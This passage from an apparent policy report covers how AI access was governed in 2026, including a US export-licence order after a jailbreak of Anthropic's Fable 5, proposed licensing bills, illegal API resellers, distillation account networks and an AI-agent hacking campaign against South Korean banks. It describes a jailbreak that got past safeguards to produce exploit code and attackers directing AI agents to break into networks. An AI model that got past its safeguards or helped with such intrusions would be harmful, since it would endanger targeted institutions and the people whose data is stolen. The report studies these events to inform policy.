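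Both companies also argue that people can benefit without direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give customers only the result. Anthropic also promises $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. This should help a hospital that only wants its systems repaired. It does much less for a small testing firm, which may lose the hospital's business to a larger competitor.

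Quick decisions at the lowest tier do not help people who need the higher ones. Members also have weaker protection than doctors registered with the DEA, who can normally get a hearing. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and its program rules describe no independent appeal. In April the company suggested that an outside body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals and publish refusal rates by firm size and country, which would show whether small and foreign applicants are getting a fair chance.

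## Government licences for using a model, June to December 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed the US government's permission to let foreigners use its two strongest models. The Commerce Department imposed this licence requirement under export-control law, and Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. No court ruled on whether the department had the power to impose it. By December, three major proposals in Congress would have given the government clearer authority over frontier models and their developers, but none would have licensed individual users.

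### A voluntary framework

President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach ten days before the Commerce Department acted. His executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for cooperating with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials would help choose.

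The order stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. This did not limit the government's powers under other laws, including export-control law. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May.

### From a jailbreak to a global shutdown

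Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was released only to Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past some of its safeguards. With this jailbreak, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

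The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. It later tested other models on the same task, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the government appears to have published no evidence against it.

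Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. He barred the company from giving foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may have been the people best placed to fix the safeguards.

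Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers that day. A payment card does not show citizenship, and Anthropic had asked only some users for identity documents. Users on business accounts were even harder to check. Suppose a software company in Ohio has 40 employees, two of them on work visas, and a coding tool that automatically uses the newest Claude model. Anthropic may see only the company's API key, not who typed each request, so the company would have to block those two employees from every tool that could pass their requests to Fable, including automated agents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* raised this problem with customers.

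More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether rival models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access.

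### A list of approved users

On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order with a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. For a few days, the government decided which organisations could use a commercial model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

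| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| July 1 | General public | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

OpenAI received no such order, but its customers also faced restricted access. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limited release to a government request and objects to making this kind of process the long-term default. OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. TechSpot reported that Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve customers case by case. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The Center for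 American Progress interprets this as making government approval of frontier releases an established practice.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models, quickly share information about jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which of these changes had persuaded officials.

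The order therefore produced a stronger filter and a closer relationship between Anthropic and the government. It is much harder to show that the order prevented an attack. If Anthropic's tests are right, a spy who lost Fable could have got the same help from several models still available. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

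### Is using a model an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls exports through published rules. It can also privately notify a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, using an "is-informed" letter that takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the bureau has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

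Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The department had reportedly never used it before. The second, a regulation, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

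The second ground fits the stated worry about spies, but not the breadth of the order. Anthropic needed a licence to give access to a Canadian programmer as well as to a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using this rule against every foreigner.

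Both grounds also require an export. Sending a controlled machine to Toronto is an export, and so is emailing its technical plans there. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing those plans to a Canadian visitor in California also counts as an export to Canada. But when a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to check some code, the model runs on a server and sends back only an answer. The programmer never receives the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

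Commerce's guidance had treated this sort of remote use as a service. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives neither the underlying technology nor the source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website in June 2026.

One of the two ways around this problem was to treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define controlled technology to include information needed to develop or use certain products, and instructions for a cyber weapon might qualify. Rozenshtein considers this theory arguable. But it would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on the whole model, which mostly produces harmless ones. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, without specifying which answers were the problem.

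The other was to argue that enough access amounts to receiving the model, because a rival can collect millions of its answers and train a copy on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this by comparing the model with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat showing a foreigner that version as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying Fable through its answers probably does not make access to it a deemed export.

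Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while the *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that treating an exchange with Fable as a release of technology is a considerable stretch. Rozenshtein's view is easier to defend when applied to the model's weights. But a rule covering only the weights would have affected some Anthropic employees and almost none of the company's customers.

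### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion argued that the order exceeded the department's powers and had caused the company "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order. Anthropic did not join the case.

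Legion dropped the suit after the models came back, so the legal question remains open. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Another customer who sued might do no better, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court, and the government can end a case by withdrawing an order before a judge decides. Anthropic got its models back through negotiation, which was possible because the Commerce Department wanted something from it, and a small customer has much less to offer.

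The Remote Access Security Act, already before Congress, would strengthen the department's position. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). In June it was with the Senate banking committee. Supporters such as FDD Action mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they could not legally buy (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), the gap that the cloud proposals of 2023 and 2024 had left open.

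The US House's *Remote Access Security Act* is worded broadly enough to cover more than chips. It would let the department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Secretary determines that this could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. If Fable were a controlled item, a French student in Boston who used it on a server in Virginia would probably be covered. The bill would settle the argument about exports in the government's favour, but it would not give the student a hearing or set criteria for judging one model more dangerous than another. The Secretary would have to keep Congress informed about planned regulations, though it is less clear that this would apply to a private letter to one company.

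### Proposals before Congress in December

Kessler told the House committee in July that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary framework. With that threat, the framework had become much less voluntary. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to replace it with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

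Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test it. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. The licence would cover the release, with few rules on who may use the model afterwards.

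Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the government would license the independent organisations that test AI models. The July version, summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), directed a Commerce official to license and oversee these verification organisations. It also set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would face outside checks and a possible block but would not need advance permission for every release.

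The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they were released or used internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months, when a model released as the law passed might be several generations old.

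Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October. It would give the government much less power. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

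Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking a training run stops a dangerous model from existing, so nobody can steal it, but officials would have to judge the model before anyone could test it.

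| Measure | What needs permission | Who can block | How to challenge a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 letter | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Commerce Secretary | Negotiation, or a lawsuit with limited grounds |
| MONITOR Act | Each release of an advanced model | Commerce regulator | Ordinary court review, unless the final law limits it |
| FRONTIER Act | Work as an independent verifier | Commerce regulator | Ordinary court review, unless the final law limits it |
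| SAFE AI Act draft | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards | Commerce Secretary | Ordinary court review, unless the final law limits it |
| Anthropic's draft | Nothing in advance | A court, at the government's request | The company can contest the block before it takes effect |
| Amodei's November plan | No general licence, but the government could stop risky training | The government | Depends on the legislation |

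Ordinary court review mainly protects developers. A hospital that lost a model because the government blocked its release would be in Legion's position, trying to challenge a decision about another company's product. These measures also would not directly stop a banned user from opening a second account, because the provider would still decide who gets an account.

### The EU, the UK and China

Other governments have also concentrated on developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model passes a computing threshold, currently 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but does not need approval before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The UK has relied on companies agreeing to let AISI test their models. AISI can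 report what it finds but cannot block a release.

China comes closest to licensing releases. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Companies generally treat registration as permission to launch. Under China's real-name rules, users must identify themselves but do not need the government's permission. None of the three appears to have a general licence for individual users of commercial models.

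### Should a government decide?

Companies already block models and exclude users, so governments would be taking over decisions that private managers now make. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition urged the Senate to let the government set mandatory safety standards, arguing that technology companies could not be trusted to write their own rules. Voters can replace a government that sets bad rules, but they have no such power over Anthropic's "sole discretion" to remove a security firm from its access program.

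The June order had little of this accountability. Lutnick issued it in a private letter and did not publish his evidence. It restricted only Anthropic's models, although competitors' models could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's evidence. The government was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A judge called the Pentagon's retaliatory measures "illegal and baseless", according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. This does not prove that the Commerce Department was also retaliating, but without published criteria, the department could not easily show that it had treated Anthropic fairly.

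Supporters of licensing can reply that a statute would fix most of these faults. It could require written reasons, a deadline and a quick hearing, and apply the same tests to every company. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a fair statutory process. The episode is therefore better evidence against government orders issued by private letter than against licensing in general.

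A single rule for all providers would also remove the commercial advantage of being lax, as it would for record-keeping and police referrals. But it would have to cover open-weight models too, or users would switch to models that nobody can withdraw.

Governments also know things that companies don't. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign military unit is testing a particular jailbreak and be unable to reveal this without exposing its source. That is a good reason to let officials act before they explain themselves publicly, but not to keep the evidence from everyone. A judge can review secret material in a closed hearing, and the four House members who questioned Lutnick offered to arrange a classified meeting. A law could let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge renewed it.

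Nationality was a poor substitute for information about individual users. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 100 million foreign users and 1,000 of them work for hostile intelligence services. Excluding all foreigners would shut out about 100,000 harmless people for each spy. American criminals would keep access, as would spies using Americans' stolen accounts. Officials could reply that citizenship is easier to establish than intentions, because it is shown on a passport, and that export law has long relied on citizenship. A rule covering only a few hostile countries would still be crude, but it would spare most foreign users. A better rule would also consider each user's intended use and account security.

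The order also hurt people the United States wanted to help. AISI was testing Fable and Mythos when it lost access, so the order interrupted work that might have found further weaknesses in their safeguards. Allied companies had to use other models. If that happens often, foreign governments will have a reason to avoid depending on American AI. The second letter helped foreign employees of approved American organisations, but Anthropic still had to negotiate access for its foreign Glasswing partners. Advance agreements with trusted institutions abroad would reduce this damage, though each country would want its own institutions included.

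Small companies are at a disadvantage under almost any of these arrangements. The June exemption went to organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. That is a sensible priority in an emergency, but it leaves out a start-up selling security tools. Small developers would also struggle to match Anthropic's offer of dedicated staff and significant computing power for government research. Bove points out that Anthropic had its own reasons to settle, because an open conflict with the administration could have disrupted its plans to go public. A regulator that can delay a company's main product has great bargaining power, even if it never formally refuses a licence.

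Reporting a jailbreak could become a way to hurt a competitor. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, so it had little obvious reason to want Fable withdrawn, but another company might. A common scale for judging jailbreaks would make such reports harder to misuse. Anthropic has proposed scoring how much extra ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Regulators would still need their own testers, since a developer benefits from low scores.

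Reviews also take time. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a policy blueprint on OpenAI's website that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but not let it block them. Under the blueprint, developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would provide little protection. If developers instead had to wait for the review to finish, understaffing would delay everyone. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on AISI's hacking tests, so a 30-day review could use up between a seventh and a quarter of the time defenders have before attackers can download a similar model. Letting trusted defenders use the model during the review would preserve most of that time.

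Licensing every user would need far more staff. Anthropic said Fable had been released to hundreds of millions of people. At ten minutes each, checking 100 million applications would take more than 9,000 officials a full year. A user licence is practical only for small groups, such as the security professionals who already apply for the strongest hacking tools. The US government is already involved in every review for Anthropic's top access tier. A law could give those applicants published criteria, written reasons for a refusal, and an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Neither Anthropic's rules nor the June list guaranteed them these protections.

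## Resellers, fraudulent accounts and open models, 2026

Identity checks, monitoring and licences affect only people who get a model from a company that applies them. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Nobody appears to have measured what share of misuse involves open models or illegal resellers. The evidence consists of a few studies of resellers, AI companies' reports on networks they have banned, and investigations of individual attacks.

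### Resold access

Because the provider deals only with the reseller, any document check or ban applies to whoever opened the reseller's account, and the customer can stay anonymous. One service that Okta examined charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price. It could charge so little because it exploited free credits meant for new cloud customers. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users. A customer of such a service loses almost nothing when an account is banned, because access is cheap and the reseller has to replace the account.

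Many of the resellers' customers are not criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unauthorised services used in research for 187 academic papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some American companies do not sell access. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed before the study was finished. A crackdown on resale would therefore affect scientists as well as hackers, although both are breaking the providers' terms.

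Resellers' customers may not get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each offer one particular model) at three popular resellers. They sent the same questions to the official and resold versions, and used a program that identifies models by their characteristic answers to chosen prompts. Eleven endpoints (46 percent) failed this identity test, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through Google but about 37 percent through the resellers.

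The most likely explanation is that some resellers secretly substitute cheaper models. But the identity test is probabilistic, so failing it does not prove substitution, and the researchers do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, based on obscure facts. Most models know the capital of France, and none can reliably recall a sufficiently obscure statistic. On questions between these extremes, a model often repeats an answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models rarely give. The auditor records the official model's answers, asks again to see how often it contradicts itself, and then asks the reseller the same questions.

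Suppose the official model changes its answer to 10 percent of such questions. If the auditor asks a reseller 100 of them, a genuine copy will differ on 20 or more only about once in 500 audits, so 20 differences are good evidence that something is wrong. In controlled trials the method caught all 155 substitutions that might have benefited a reseller and wrongly flagged none of 16 genuine endpoints. Fang and colleagues then audited 28 endpoints on six real platforms and flagged seven, most of which advertised expensive proprietary models.

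When resellers substitute weaker models, they limit the harm somewhat, since a criminal who pays for a frontier model may get a much weaker one. But ten of the endpoints in the first audit and 21 in the second passed, so much of the resold access is probably genuine. Neither sample was random, and neither study covered what customers used the models for.

Resellers can also read everything their customers send, and Okta warns that they may leak or sell it. This is a serious risk for an honest company if one of its programmers uses a reseller to save money. If police seized a reseller's servers, the records could help them identify an abuser. But many resellers take cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details, so the records might not include a name.

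### Account networks used for copying models

The largest networks of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic has described belonged to customers who wanted to copy Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distil Claude.

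The laboratories got much of their access through resellers with large pools of accounts. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," Anthropic said, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026). According to TryHackMe, Anthropic's investigators noticed heavy traffic focused on a narrow set of abilities, very repetitive prompts and accounts acting together. They could see these patterns without checking anyone's identity. Copying a model takes a huge number of answers, so it is easier to detect than a criminal's use of a model for one break-in.

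Anthropic attributed a later, larger campaign to the technology company Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. Anthropic had begun checking identity documents for some accounts in April, but this did not prevent the campaign. Outsiders cannot tell how many other attempts the checks stopped.

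Anthropic has a commercial interest in this evidence. According to Fortune (2026), the campaigns targeted abilities that Anthropic thinks set Claude apart, such as complex reasoning and coding. Anthropic could lose customers to a successful copy, so it has a strong reason to look for copying and to describe it as a security threat. Its argument that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards is plausible, but it also supports restrictions on Anthropic's competitors.

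The account and exchange totals come from Anthropic's own records, and no outsider appears to have checked them. Linking accounts to a particular laboratory also takes more judgement than counting them. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar conduct, which gave the accusations some support. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how much Chinese AI depends on copying. They provide even less information about ordinary criminals, who need far fewer answers and are therefore harder to notice.

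### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

Between late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). The stolen data included customers' names, incomes and borrowing histories.

CrowdStrike investigated the campaign in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), and Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, gives the fullest account of the findings. The attacker mainly used ARTEX, an open-source program from China in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a network and try to break in. Its developer intended it for security testing. ARTEX needs a language model to direct it, and the attacker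 chose DeepSeek's v4.1-flash.

The attacker also used Claude Code and asked it where to sell the stolen data. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, and in some sessions the attacker had connected it to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and xAI's Grok 4.6. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether any session used a Claude model. If none did, Anthropic had no conversations to monitor.

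The attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so at least one company could probably have seen the requests. Abusers who choose an open-weight model often still rent access from a hosting company, because running a large model takes expensive hardware. The host could look for signs of hacking and close the account, but the abuser could then use the same model through another host.

CrowdStrike traced the South Korean bank breaches to a single internet address. The server there had a publicly readable folder containing a document that pointed to a second server, in Hong Kong, where the attacker had left Claude Code session histories open to anyone. In one session, the attacker asked for help writing a CV and gave personal details, including an age of 26. These details may be the attacker's own, but CrowdStrike could not confirm this, and an earlier message gave a birth date in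 2007, which does not match that age (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*).

ARTEX's developer stopped publishing the code after the attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Modified copies in English and Korean remained available. Later that month, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a spying group that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Martin adds that the FBI has warned of criminals and state-sponsored groups using ARTEX.

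### How much time defenders have

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months in general ability. The gap is wider in hacking, where the research group Epoch AI (2026) put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, near the top of AISI's range of four to seven months.

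Suppose a new closed model finds a serious flaw in hospital software on the day the software's maker gets access to the model. The maker takes 60 days to write and test a repair, and hospitals take another 60 to install it. If an equally capable open model is released six months after the flaw is found, the hospitals will have installed the repair about two months earlier. A release after three months would give attackers about a month to find and use the flaw before the hospitals finish installing the repair.

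Those 120 days are optimistic, because few of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed. Anthropic gave its first partners Mythos Preview in April 2026, so with a lag of six to seven months, an open equivalent would have arrived in October or November. Open models may take longer to match an unusually strong model, but any unrepaired flaws will still be there when they do.

The delay also protects only against abilities that existing open models lack. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting in the autumn was new, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Withholding the latest model does little to prevent such attacks. The agents were also conspicuous on the networks they attacked, so a bank that monitored its own systems had a good chance of noticing them.

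If Chinese laboratories keep up partly by copying American models, stopping account networks might delay them further. How much longer they would take without copying is unknown.

### What each tool can reach

| Tool | Resold access | Networks of fraudulent accounts | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Raise the reseller's costs but do not identify its customers | Make replacement accounts slower and dearer to open | No effect on downloaded copies |
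| Usage monitoring | Can detect misuse and close the reseller's account | Works well against heavy, repetitive traffic | Possible only where a company hosts the model |
| Warnings between companies | Help providers recognise the same reseller | Help providers find linked accounts | Could reach hosting companies that take part |
| Police referrals | May lead to the reseller, and sometimes to its records | Of limited use when the operators are abroad | Must usually come from victims or security firms |
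| Tiered access or licences | Keep the most dangerous abilities out of ordinary resold accounts | Do the same, unless someone steals or shares an approved account | Delay access until open models catch up |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Could identify resellers that rent servers | Could identify operators that rent servers | Miss people who use their own computers |

Tiered access has the broadest effect because it does not depend on catching anyone. Someone who buys a resold ordinary account gets only the abilities that ordinary accounts have, however many times it has been resold.

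None of the tools works against a person who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. Stopping misuse then depends on victims' security and ordinary police work. The checks proposed for American cloud companies would have come closest to covering this case, but they never took effect.

### The dispute over displacement

Sceptics think that people with bad intentions will move to a reseller or an open model, while everyone else has to prove their identity. Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, argues that the South Korean case supports this view. CrowdStrike found its suspect through files the attacker had left behind, and Avis doubts that an identity register for AI users would have worked any better. She also fears that governments will use such attacks to justify identity checks for everyone.

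The case only partly supports her. CrowdStrike relied on the attacker being unusually careless and still could not confirm who the attacker was. A verified account might have identified them, but someone who buys access from a reseller may never have to show an identity document, so identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have helped.

Okta argues that stronger security at sign-up would make mass-produced fake accounts unprofitable, though it would not stop a determined person. It also recommends replacing permanent access keys with short-lived ones, so that resellers have less to sell. Okta sells this kind of technology, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its reasoning is sound for resellers, who need a constant supply of cheap accounts and lose money when each one costs more.

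The disagreement is largely about two quantities. Let *d* be the share of blocked abusers who switch to another model, and *e* the harm they do there as a fraction of the harm they would have done with the original. A restriction then reduces the harm from those abusers by

1 − *de*.

If 80 percent of misusers switch to an alternative and do 90 percent as much harm with it, the restriction prevents 28 percent of the harm. If 95 percent switch and do 95 percent as much harm, it prevents only about 10 percent, while placing the same burden on honest users.

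The values probably vary widely by type of misuse. A spammer can switch to an open model and lose almost nothing, so *d* and *e* are both close to one. Someone who needs an ability found only in the newest closed models will do much less harm with an older model, at least for a few months. Checks on the strongest hacking tools are therefore easier to justify than checks on everyone who uses a chatbot.

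Better data could narrow the dispute. Agencies such as the NCSC could record, for each attack they investigate, which model the attacker used and whether access came from a direct account, a reseller or a downloaded copy. Even a few hundred cases would give a rough idea of how much misuse is beyond the providers' reach. Security firms that already track hacking groups could record how soon each group resumed after a ban, which model it used and how much it achieved.

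Providers could help by introducing new checks in some countries or for some products before others. If abuse fell where a check applied and didn't rise elsewhere, the check would have reduced abuse overall. Providers would also need to publish how many honest users failed the check or gave up.

Resale prices are another measure of whether stricter checks work. If the checks make genuine frontier access scarce, its grey-market price should rise. A price that stayed at a tenth of the official rate after a provider tightened its checks would suggest that resellers had found a way around them. Researchers would have to confirm that each seller was supplying the real model, but Fang and colleagues' test costs only about 67 cents per audit, even for GPT-6 Astra.

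## Police, courts and sentences in cases of AI misuse

No provider can stop someone from misusing an open-weight model at home, but police can seize the computer. In 2026, police asked AI companies for user data far more often than before, and courts sentenced several people who had used a chatbot to plan crimes. Only a handful of such cases exist, compared with millions of account bans. But police and courts have powers that providers lack, and they must follow rules that protect the accused.

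### How police get chat records

American police can get a user's data from a provider in three main ways. Investigators can often issue a subpoena without a judge, which is enough to get "non-content" data, such as a name, email address and payment details. Conversations count as "content", and OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires a search warrant or its equivalent for them. To get a warrant, an officer must persuade a judge that the account probably holds evidence of a crime. If someone's life is in danger, police can ask for data without a subpoena or warrant, but they must explain why there is no time to get one, and OpenAI can refuse.

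Suppose a detective in Ohio is investigating a phishing gang and finds a ChatGPT receipt among a suspect's papers. The detective first sends OpenAI a preservation request so that it doesn't delete the chats on its normal schedule. OpenAI keeps a copy for 90 days, and for another 90 if the detective asks. The detective uses a subpoena to find out whose name and card are on the account, then uses that and other evidence to apply for a warrant for the chats from particular dates. OpenAI normally tells the user before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids this or telling the user would be dangerous.

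Foreign police may have to wait much longer. OpenAI answers some foreign orders directly, but others must go through a formal request from one government to another. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average, which is longer than the roughly six months covered by OpenAI's two preservation periods.

OpenAI publishes the number of requests it receives. The table combines its reports for late 2024, late 2025 and early 2026.

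| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

AI companies do not always give police the user data they request. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content, 146 of 224 requests for non-content data, and one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic received 22 requests for user data in the same six months and provided data for nine of them.

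Total requests to OpenAI rose elevenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, but misuse didn't necessarily rise as much. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled over the period, and police were also learning that chats can be useful evidence in ordinary cases. A request may concern a murder victim's account or a missing person. In Missouri, a student damaged 17 vehicles and then asked ChatGPT what to do, according to Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026). The chats ended up in the police file, though AI played no part in the damage.

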